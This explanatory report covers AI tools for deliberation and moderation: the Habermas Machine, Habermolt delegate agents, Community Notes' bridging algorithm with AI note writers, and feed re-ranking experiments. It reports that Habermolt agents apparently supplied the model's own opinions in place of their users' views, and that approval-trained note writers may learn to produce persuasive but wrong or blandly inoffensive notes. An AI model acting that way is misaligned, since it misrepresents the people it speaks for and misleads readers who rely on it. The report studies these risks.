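These effects are small, but they varied a lot between people. If someone was one standard deviation more worried than average about the risks of AI, their interest would fall by about 0.47 points, compared with only about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried than average. People who saw large benefits in AI had no objection to it. Participants seemed especially reluctant to let AI summarize contributions and combine opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine does. They were less reluctant to let it check facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to that.

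The machine gives a minority weight according to how many of its members take part. If the shopkeepers on Station Road distrusted AI more than the cycling parents did, fewer of them would take part, and a statement that was fair to those present would underrepresent the shopkeepers. However, the Germans were only imagining these discussions, and trying the process might win over some of the sceptics. Many people who had used the Habermas Machine said they liked it, but they had already agreed to take part in a study, so we can learn little from them about people who would refuse.

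People may trust the machine too much. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may have rated it highly because they thought it was objective, without understanding its designers' choices, such as how to count rankings. Researchers could test this by showing groups the same statement and telling half of them that a person had written it. They could also explain the voting rule to some participants and see whether their ratings changed.

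### Successors and untested ideas

Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the main experiment. The team's three large tests and the citizens' assembly gave similar results, but they all used the same machine and only British participants. The models are also old. In 2024, the small specialized version of Chinchilla still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that the researchers had given instructions but hadn't trained for the task. It might not do better than today's models.

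*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Habermas Machine that doesn't require people to be present. On a public website, an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins discussions on their behalf. The agents write opinions and candidate statements, rank the candidates, and choose a winner with the Schulze method. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them something the agent has done that they may want to check.

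The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". More detailed notes on the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more unusual views to begin with. Still, the agents often seem to have supplied the model's opinion when they lacked the user's.

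Habermolt also removes whatever chance the original process gave participants to learn. Colin's and Ruth's agents could agree overnight on two disabled bays without either person having read about the other's concerns.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes showing participants where each part of a group statement came from. The system would link every clause to the contributions that seem to have influenced it. To check a link, it would remove a contribution, rewrite the clause and see what changed. It would also have to name any remaining conflict of values, and people could challenge clauses that misrepresented them.

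This is still a design that Zaghouani hasn't tested on a group. It would let Ruth click on "some customers can't walk far" and find that it came from Colin. A trial could compare groups who saw these links with groups who saw the same statement without them, then ask everyone to restate an opponent's view.

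## Community Notes: text that people on opposing sides both rate helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), uses real ratings from a very large group, whereas the Habermas Machine predicts which statement a small group will endorse. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add missing context. According to X, a note appears under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Researchers call this *bridging-based ranking*, which means choosing content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. Some researchers have also applied it to whole feeds.

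X has let language models write notes since September 2025, though people still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 a single model-based writer run by X was producing 52% of the notes the public saw.

Suppose somebody posts, "The council is closing Station Road to cars." A volunteer adds a note with a link to the council's drawings: "The plan removes 14 parking spaces. Both lanes stay open to traffic." Ruth and Colin could easily both rate the note helpful.

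### How the algorithm scores a note

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm tries to predict every rating with one formula:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater's intercept + note's intercept + (rater's factor × note's factor)*

The rater's intercept measures how generous that person usually is. The factors are positions on a line, which the algorithm calculates only from who has rated which notes alike. On X, the line mostly corresponds to politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. Multiplying the two factors gives a positive number when the rater and the note are on the same side, so the formula predicts higher ratings for notes from the rater's own side. The note's intercept is the approval that generosity and viewpoint can't explain. This score has to reach a threshold, which is 0.40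 in X's core model.

In a simplified example, the overall mean is 0.5 and all four raters have an intercept of 0. Two raters have a factor of +1 and two have a factor of −1.

| Ratings from the +1 raters | Ratings from the −1 raters | Note's factor | Note's intercept | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

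In the first row, a note factor of 0.5 predicts ratings of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from one side and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the other. Viewpoint explains all four ratings, so the intercept is 0. In the last row, viewpoint explains none of the ratings, so the intercept accounts for them.

With equal numbers on each side, a simple average would rank these notes in the same order. The formula matters when one side has more raters. If nine raters at +1 call a note helpful and one rater at −1 doesn't, 90% approve. But a note factor of 0.5 still predicts all ten ratings exactly, so the intercept is 0. X would have displayed this note under the form of majority rule it used until the end of February 2022, which displayed notes with at least 84% approval (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

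The real system is stricter. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains that besides an intercept of at least 0.40, a note currently needs a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and has to pass several smaller checks. The algorithm also shrinks every intercept towards zero, as though about nine extra raters had found the note no better or worse than expected:

*note's intercept = average surplus × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)*

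The surplus is how far a rating exceeds the one expected from the rater's generosity and viewpoint. The unanimous note in the example has an average surplus of 0.5, so with four ratings its intercept would be 0.5 × 4 ÷ 13, or about 0.15. It would need 36 equally favourable ratings to reach 0.40. Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum at about ten, probably because the rating expected from real raters is often below 0.5, which leaves room for a larger surplus. The shrinkage stops a handful of friends from getting a note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

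### A live test of model-written notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence about each post, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one if it did. It declined to write notes for 36% of the posts, mostly on the grounds that readers were unlikely to find them misleading.

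The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, though only 814 posts had notes from both. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. X labelled the system's notes as AI-written, so raters could have rated them lower for that reason.

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the model's notes a larger share of "helpful" ratings than they gave the human notes. After adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, the advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, which could be due to chance. The fitted curve implies that people furthest to the right preferred the human notes, although such curves are least reliable at the ends.

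Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They ticked good sources more often for the model's notes than for human notes (58% of favourable ratings against 51%), and argumentative or biased writing less often (15% of unfavourable ratings against 22%). But they were more likely to say the model's note wasn't needed (37% against 26%), often because it had corrected a joke or an opinion.

Although the model's notes were rated better, X displayed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The main reason seems to be that the model's notes came later. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The model's notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and the algorithm shrinks a note's score more when it has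 fewer ratings.

For example, suppose two notes are equally good and both have an average surplus of 0.52. The first has 51 ratings, so it scores 0.52 × 51 ÷ 60, or 0.44, and X displays it. The second has 22 ratings, so it scores 0.52 × 22 ÷ 31, or 0.37, and X doesn't display it.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The model's notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Their display rate was also higher, but that difference could be due to chance. People who rated both a model's note and a human's note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, they rated the model's note higher 54% of the time, a real but modest advantage.

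### Why the published success rates differ

Other analyses of the same public data seem to contradict this result. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, and X displayed these AI notes twice as often as the human ones. Miller and colleagues' figures for June 2026 seem to differ from both results.

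| Source | Notes counted | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Notes on posts that one AI writer chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute | Only notes with a final verdict, helpful or not | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Miller and colleagues | For AI, posts on which X's own writer submitted a note; for people, notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings | 7.9% to 10.5%, depending on the feed | 10.4% |

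The choice of posts explains much of the difference. Human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time on the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's test, but 8.9% of the time across the whole platform. People also write notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone will rate, and 18% of their notes argue that a post is *not* misleading, which AI writers can't do. So R Street's comparison probably exaggerates how much better the models write. Still, AI notes also succeeded more often in politics, where X displayed 15.8% of them and 5.7% of human ones.

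R Street measures quality using only notes with a verdict, to exclude those that too few people rated. This also excludes notes that X's polarization filter blocked because their support came from one side. The 88.8% success rate therefore omits the notes that failed to bridge a divide, so it is weak evidence of how well models write notes that both sides find helpful.

By June 2026, X's own AI writer was submitting 41% of all notes. It could work on that scale because it also wrote notes on posts that few users had flagged, where it is harder to get a note displayed. Its display rate of roughly 8% to 10% is therefore lower than the 18% that R Street found for AI writers in earlier months. Yet its 41% of submissions produced 52% of displayed notes, so each of its notes was about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as a note from anyone else. The human display rate of 10.4% isn't a fair comparison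 because it excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, which make up more than half of all undecided notes.

AI and human writers also tend to cover different posts. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write another. That is plausible, though some may have lost interest in competing with an AI that had usually written a note first.

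### Learning to write for approval

A model can also combine notes that people have written. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note displayed. Sometimes each note contained only part of the answer. On a post claiming that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected, one note said that he had no authority to cancel it, and another said that his administration planned to keep medical debt off credit reports. The merged note, or "Supernote", included both points.

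The method resembles the Habermas Machine. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidate notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how a randomly chosen jury of contributors would rate each one. The Community Notes formula turns those predictions into scores, and the method picks the highest-scoring note, provided it avoids opinion and adds no new links.

Forty-two Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing note on 100 posts and preferred the Supernote 75% of the time. In a follow-up experiment on 40 posts, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 62% of the time, so the simulated jury evidently improved the choice. However, De and colleagues tested only posts where their own model predicted that the Supernote would win. When they put the ratings from the main experiment into the Community Notes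 formula, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, both below the threshold.

The next step is to train the model that writes the notes on the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, calling it "reinforcement learning from community feedback". Another model would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a draft, the formula would turn those predictions into a note intercept, and the writer would learn to produce notes with higher intercepts. The researchers, some of whom work on Community Notes, warned that a writer trained for higher intercepts could become good at producing notes that are persuasive but wrong. It could also settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. On Station Road, it might write "Plans for the road are still under discussion", which is unobjectionable but not useful.

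X has since built a system with much the same aim. It writes notes with a version of Grok that X trained on what volunteer contributors had found helpful. A second model rejects drafts that it predicts probably won't win contributors' approval. Once a note has three ratings, a third model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. This saves contributors a lot of work, because the system produced over half of the displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings.

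The rules for AI writers also reward approval. X limits how many notes a writer can submit based on its success rate, which is the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer with a 20% rate can submit up to 500 notes a day, but one with a 10% rate can submit only 50. An accurate note that one side will reject therefore reduces the writer's allowance, and a well-trained writer will probably learn to avoid such notes.

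Some of X's checks concern accuracy, including one that compares a post's pictures with those in the cited source. But Miller and colleagues report how often, how quickly and how widely their notes appeared, not how many were true. They cite an earlier study in which 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the raters' judgment, but those notes were written before X had any AI writers, including any trained to win the raters' approval.

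### Accurate notes that never appear

The Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026 shows what can happen when one side doesn't want to believe a correction. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) discusses a rumour that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had added the votes for one group of candidates 60 seconds before those for another, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

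DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly explained that the rumour was false, and X displayed none of them. Nearly all the notes had plenty of ratings but weren't shown because the raters disagreed, even though the county's records were public and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had called the claim false. Thirteen of the notes were written entirely by AI, which evidently couldn't find wording that the raters agreed on either.

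DiResta concludes that a committed faction can veto a basic fact-check. She downloaded the data on June 10, but X lets a note's status change for two weeks, so a few notes may have appeared later, after most people had stopped reading about the count. This is also only one case, which she examined because the system had failed. But a 2025 review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reported that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 presidential election never appeared.

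A defender of the rule could reply that showing the notes wouldn't have persuaded people who had already rejected them, and that X would have looked partisan. DiResta accepts that many people dismissed platforms' earlier official fact-checks. But other readers hadn't made up their minds, and they saw the rumour without a correction.

The formula may also measure the wrong kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 213 million ratings with two factors per rater. The first factor separated left from right. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, was largely independent of the first and helped predict ratings that weren't used to fit the model. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second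 factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

X's formula has one factor, so it records these notes as weakly polarized and not very helpful, and loses the information that one group liked them. But adding the second factor didn't raise their intercepts, and some may be worse notes. The finding is more useful as a warning about what counts as bridging, because two conservatives, one who trusts the county's election office and one who doesn't, may disagree about a note on the vote count as sharply as a Democrat and a Republican would.

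Other notes fail because someone organizes against them. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that appeared about three hours after a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy. The account that posted it asked its Telegram subscribers, of whom there were at least 160,000, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note was gone.

Many more notes fail because they get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that passed every other check in the core model and fell short only on the intercept. A third of them would have reached 0.40 if they had kept receiving ratings as good as the ones they already had. So the fact that a note isn't displayed is weak evidence that the two sides disagree about it. The problem was growing before AI writers arrived. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025)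 reports that the share of notes X displayed had been broadly falling since May 2024.

Laprevotte proposes that X display a note if its support from each side is at least as strong as it was for five previously displayed notes, and the opposition is no stronger, with some extra safeguards. In a replay of ten months of data, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had displayed. Raters whom X had picked at random liked the additional notes about as much as the ones that only X's rule had chosen (86% and 87% favourable). However, the proposed rule makes manipulation in favour of a note easier. Five established accounts working together could get 18% of the notes they targeted displayed, compared with 4% under X's current rule.

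### What shared approval says about two people

If Ruth and Colin both rate the note about Station Road as helpful, they agree that it is a useful correction, but they may have opposite reasons. Colin might like it because it tells people how much parking the shops will lose, and Ruth because it shows that drivers can still get through. The algorithm records a 1 from each of them. Neither learns the other's reason, or even that the other has rated the note.

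The shared fact could still improve their argument. If Colin accepted that both lanes will stay open, he would find it harder to believe that the scheme is meant to get every car off the road. But that fact is about the council's plan, so he might still believe that Ruth privately wants much more.

Even if a note described Colin's opinion, it would need approval only from contributors who usually disagree with each other, and he might not be one of them. Other shopkeepers and other cyclists could all approve "Traders object to losing passing trade", even though it doesn't mention his customers who can't walk far. Only Colin could say whether the note restated his opinion fairly.

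Writing for approval from both sides doesn't seem to make contributors friendlier to each other, either. Bertani and colleagues compared English-language notes and ratings from the eight months before X adopted the bridging algorithm with those from the seven months after. A score for how neatly contributors divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of interactions between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that new contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdict, and spotting an obvious flaw takes less effort than checking that a note's sources support it. The algorithm may not have caused either trend, because the number of contributors grew and other things on the platform changed during the study, though the results were similar for people who took part in both periods.

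Mohammadi and colleagues' review cites research in which displayed notes increased anger in the replies to a post by 13% and moral outrage by 16%, with larger effects for political posts. Some of that anger may be directed at the person who posted something false, which would mean the note worked as a correction. But a public correction followed by angry replies is unlikely to make that person feel understood.

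Community Notes is also poorly suited to correcting the misreadings that started the quarrel on Station Road. When Colin wrote that people like Ruth won't stop until every car is off the road, he was giving his opinion of her. A note could correct his misreading by accurately pointing out that she had asked only for a kerb between the bikes and the traffic. But raters often mark notes on opinions as unnecessary, so a note writer trained on their ratings would probably not write one on Colin's comment.

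## Re-ranking social media feeds to lower hostility

Most social media feeds put the posts a user is most likely to engage with at the top, and an angry reply counts as engagement. When Ruth snaps at Colin, a platform may treat her reply as a sign that she wants more posts like his. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that its system for predicting replies had contributed most to the "ragebait" people saw, because their angry replies brought them more of it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) and found that engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts attacking the other side, compared with a feed in time order.

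A different ranking might therefore make people less hostile without rewording anything they write. Language models make this practical because they can read every post in a feed as it loads. The largest test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which compared five alternative ways of choosing posts.

### Five ways to change a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five ranking algorithms with Americans who used Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. Three of the algorithms came from a competition in which researchers submitted ideas and judges helped to select the winners. The organizers added the other two. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the text of the first few dozen posts on a page to the researchers' server and displayed the altered list a moment later. The platforms weren't involved.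 The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds.

About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week made up the sample. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five methods or to a control group with an unaltered feed.

| Method | What it did to the feed | How it chose |
|---|---|---|
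| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Classifiers scored six constructive qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | The same, minus scores for hostile qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts | GPT-4o looked for posts that defy party stereotypes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts | GPT-4o-mini guessed whether both parties would like a post |
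| Add News | Added news, up to 15% of the feed | A language model matched news stories to posts the user had seen |

A *classifier* is a program that estimates how likely a text is to have some quality. The two reordering methods used experimental classifiers from Perspective, a Google tool best known for detecting abusive comments. Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded the two methods, built the classifiers by training a language model on people's ratings of 11,973 online comments. The six constructive, or "bridging", qualities were reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, personal stories and affinity, which means referring to shared interests or outlooks. Given one comment that raters considered respectful and one they didn't, the classifier would score the respectful one higher 96% of the time. For affinity, the figure was 86%. The researchers dropped a seventh quality, nuance,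 because its classifier mostly detected long comments.

For Diverse Approval, GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post. A post needed at least 3 on both ratings. Community Notes uses a similar idea but counts real people's approval. Diverse Approval relies on the model's predictions, which the team didn't systematically check. That is a weakness because models often exaggerate what partisans believe.

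Challenging Stereotypes selected surprising posts, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California, and filtered out posts that seemed designed to cause outrage. It also selected posts that a person would probably disagree with from a source they usually agreed with. Add News drew on 95 outlets with good reliability ratings, giving moderate outlets half the weight and left-leaning and right-leaning ones a quarter each. It didn't take tone into account.

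### One thread in a different order

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the method that bears most directly on an argument, because it reorders comments as well as posts. It gives each comment a score:

*score = average bridging − ½ × average divisive rhetoric − ½ × average toxicity*

The divisive rhetoric category includes fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and "us against them" language. The toxicity average covers insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity and general toxicity.

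Suppose the Station Road comments appear on Facebook, along with one from a neighbour called Priya. The scores here are invented.

| Comment | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya: "My mum uses a walking frame, so I see why the bays matter. Could they keep two?" | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Colin's first comment, about his customers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
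| Ruth's reply, about parking, the van and the kerb | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Colin's last comment, about "people like you" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.35 |

Ruth's bridging score is the average of 0.9 for her personal story, 0.4 for reasoning, 0.2 for compassion and 0.1 for each of the other three qualities. If the method used bridging alone, her reply would appear above Colin's first comment. Subtracting the scores for hostile qualities puts her reply below his comment, because she accused him of valuing parking above a child's life.

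People who open the thread now see Priya's question first, and some may answer it instead of joining the fight. Colin's remark about "people like you" moves to the bottom, which is probably good for everyone. But the method ranks whole comments, so Ruth's accusation also pushes down what she wrote about the van and the kerb. Readers who stop after two comments won't learn why she wants the lane.

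The classifiers also don't check whether a comment describes anyone's view correctly. If Ruth wrote, "I really respect our traders, and I just wish they cared about children as much as parking," her comment would politely repeat her misreading and might score well. If Colin answered, "I never said that. I'm worried about customers who can't walk far," he would correct her, but his comment shows little curiosity, compassion or affinity to raise its score. Budak (2026), one of the project's researchers, lists the reliance on toxicity scores among its difficulties in the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

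### A little less polarized, but no more empathetic

The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined warmth towards each party's supporters and comfort with having them as friends. Across all five methods, the index fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

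The evidence for even this small effect is not very strong. The fall in the index is statistically significant, but the 1.5-degree change just misses the usual threshold (p is about 0.06). The researchers had also planned to test ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance. The estimates for all five methods were in the right direction, but they aren't independent confirmations because the methods shared one control group.

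Other outcomes matter more for Ruth and Colin. Participants said how hard they found it to see things from the other party's point of view, and whether they thought it important to try. The pooled effect on these answers was close to zero, and the margin of error rules out an improvement larger than about 0.07 standard deviations. Participants also guessed how far the other party's supporters would justify political violence, the study's closest measure of misreadings, and those guesses didn't change significantly either. Challenging Stereotypes was designed partly to correct people's exaggerated ideas of their opponents, but its estimated effect on these guesses was slightly in the wrong direction, perhaps by chance.

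People were slightly more inclined to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100, but their experiences on the platforms got a little worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The index of experiences was based on whether they said they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them negatively or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and more political news may be unpleasant to read.

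### Which methods worked, and what they did to screen time

Two methods reduced polarization significantly on their own. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance or fell short of the usual threshold.

| Method | Polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | (−0.015) | (−0.30) | (+0.15) | (−0.19) |
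| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | (−0.020) | −0.46 | +0.36 | (−0.14) |
| Diverse Approval | (−0.011) | (+0.06) | −0.51 | (+0.01) |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | (+0.19) | (−0.04) |

It's unclear whether hiding hostility matters more than promoting kindness. Raising bridging comments worked only when the method also lowered toxic ones, but the two reordering methods didn't differ significantly from each other, and Add News worked without lowering anything. Better knowledge of the news doesn't seem to explain the effect of Add News, since it left people no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

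Diverse Approval, the method closest to Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect and was the only one to reduce time on X. This is weak evidence about ranking by real approval from both sides, because the method used a model's predictions of approval.

In the paper's main estimates, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These estimates supposedly cover all five methods, but those for X and Reddit match the combined results for the two reordering methods to three decimal places, and the Facebook estimate differs by only 0.001. The statistical model probably got no usable comparison from the other three methods, which started about a month later. A simple average of the five methods' estimates for X would be a rise of only about 0.13 minutes a day.

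The paper's subtitle says the method reduces polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which overstates the result. Participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook through the extension, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the main reported changes amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. X might welcome this result, but Facebook probably wouldn't. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed.

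### Earlier experiments on X and Facebook

The Challenge built on a shorter experiment that changed feeds only on X. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a similar browser extension with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgments of facts. A post with at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

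The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the researchers only recorded normal behaviour. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. Another group saw more hostile posts than its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they hadn't removed anything because they were wary of concerns about censorship.

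| Feed | Warmth towards the other party | Anger while scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | −5.05 points |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | +5.13 points |

Both scales run from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended. The effects went in opposite directions in the two groups, which is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. Most participants didn't notice a difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. By the final survey, though, the groups no longer differed significantly in their emotions, and nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted.

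Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's is the rise in warmth towards the other party, while Stray's is the fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. In the Challenge, about half of that fall seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which would not help Colin. Warmth towards opponents probably rose by closer to 0.7 degrees.

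Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had found no effect on polarization. In one, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), researchers worked with Meta to show people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Researchers in related studies put feeds in time order, limited reshared posts or removed political advertisements. According to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, Piccardi's result appears to contradict research done with the platform's approval.

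Both results can be right, because the Meta studies changed where posts came from or put them in chronological order, rather than changing how hostile they were. A feed with fewer posts from allies may contain more angry posts from opponents. Chronological order also made little difference to affective polarization on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative than a chronological feed did, but Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization stayed the same.

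Alternatively, X may just be different. In the Challenge, the effect was about half as large among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before treatment (−0.015), and it could have been zero. Adding people who used X for up to five minutes a week brought it back to −0.027, so the data don't settle whether re-ranking works on Facebook and Reddit alone. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what holds for Facebook may not hold for TikTok, and that X itself has changed.

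### What changes for two people in a thread

Ranking could help Ruth and Colin mainly by changing what they read next and who joins in. If Priya's comment is at the top, other neighbours may write about disabled bays, and Colin may learn that somebody on Ruth's side of the road cares about his customers. Fewer strangers will defend or attack Colin if his last comment is at the bottom.

But the extension changed only one person's screen. Ruth might see Priya's comment first, while Colin, who didn't have the extension, would still see Ruth's accusation. So the experiment couldn't test what happens when everyone in a thread sees the calmer order. That would require a platform or newspaper to randomize whole threads, then ask the people arguing in them to restate each other's views.

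*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) compared news comments in time order with comments ranked by constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. On political articles, ranking by constructiveness or curiosity made the comments seem more respectful, informative, trustworthy and interesting. Putting personal stories first had no such effect. That is a little discouraging for Ruth, because the story about the van is the best part of her comment. The ratings measure how a discussion looks to its readers, but the people arguing in it may feel no better understood.

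Re-ranking also doesn't explain either person's view to the other. A mediator could tell Ruth that Colin is worried about customers who can't walk far, and a rewriting assistant could suggest that she acknowledge his concern. A feed can only show her a comment about it if somebody has written one. If the feed hides Colin's angry remark, his misreading may also go uncorrected, as can happen when a rewriting assistant deletes an accusation.

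### What might happen if a platform adopted it

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform did the re-ranking itself. A platform could change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who became less hostile would share less hostile material with others. And politicians, journalists and other creators might write more constructively if that was how they could reach an audience.

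The first reason is plausible, given how few minutes a day the extension affected. Piccardi's participants spent much longer on X, a median of 19 minutes a day and an average of 44, and saw almost no hostile posts. Their warmth towards the other party still rose by only two degrees, though the change to their feeds lasted just a week. More exposure would probably increase the effect, but it seems unlikely to raise it from two degrees to twenty.

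An experiment on the opposite kind of ranking gives some support for the second. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where each visitor's clicks affected the order that later visitors saw. People with extreme views were more likely to highlight articles, the site's version of a "like". When the site rewarded highlights heavily and gave the left, centre and right separate rankings, the articles that extreme users preferred rose, and more moderate users clicked on them too. Weakening those rewards across a whole platform might therefore do more than changing one person's feed. But the study measured what people clicked on, not how they felt about opponents.

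The third reason could work in either direction. Creators who know that a classifier rewards compassion and personal stories can add both to an unfair attack. The Challenge didn't face this problem because hardly anyone was writing for its rankings. A platform would have to keep updating its classifiers, much as it does with spam filters, and some sincere but blunt people would lose readers to smoother writers.

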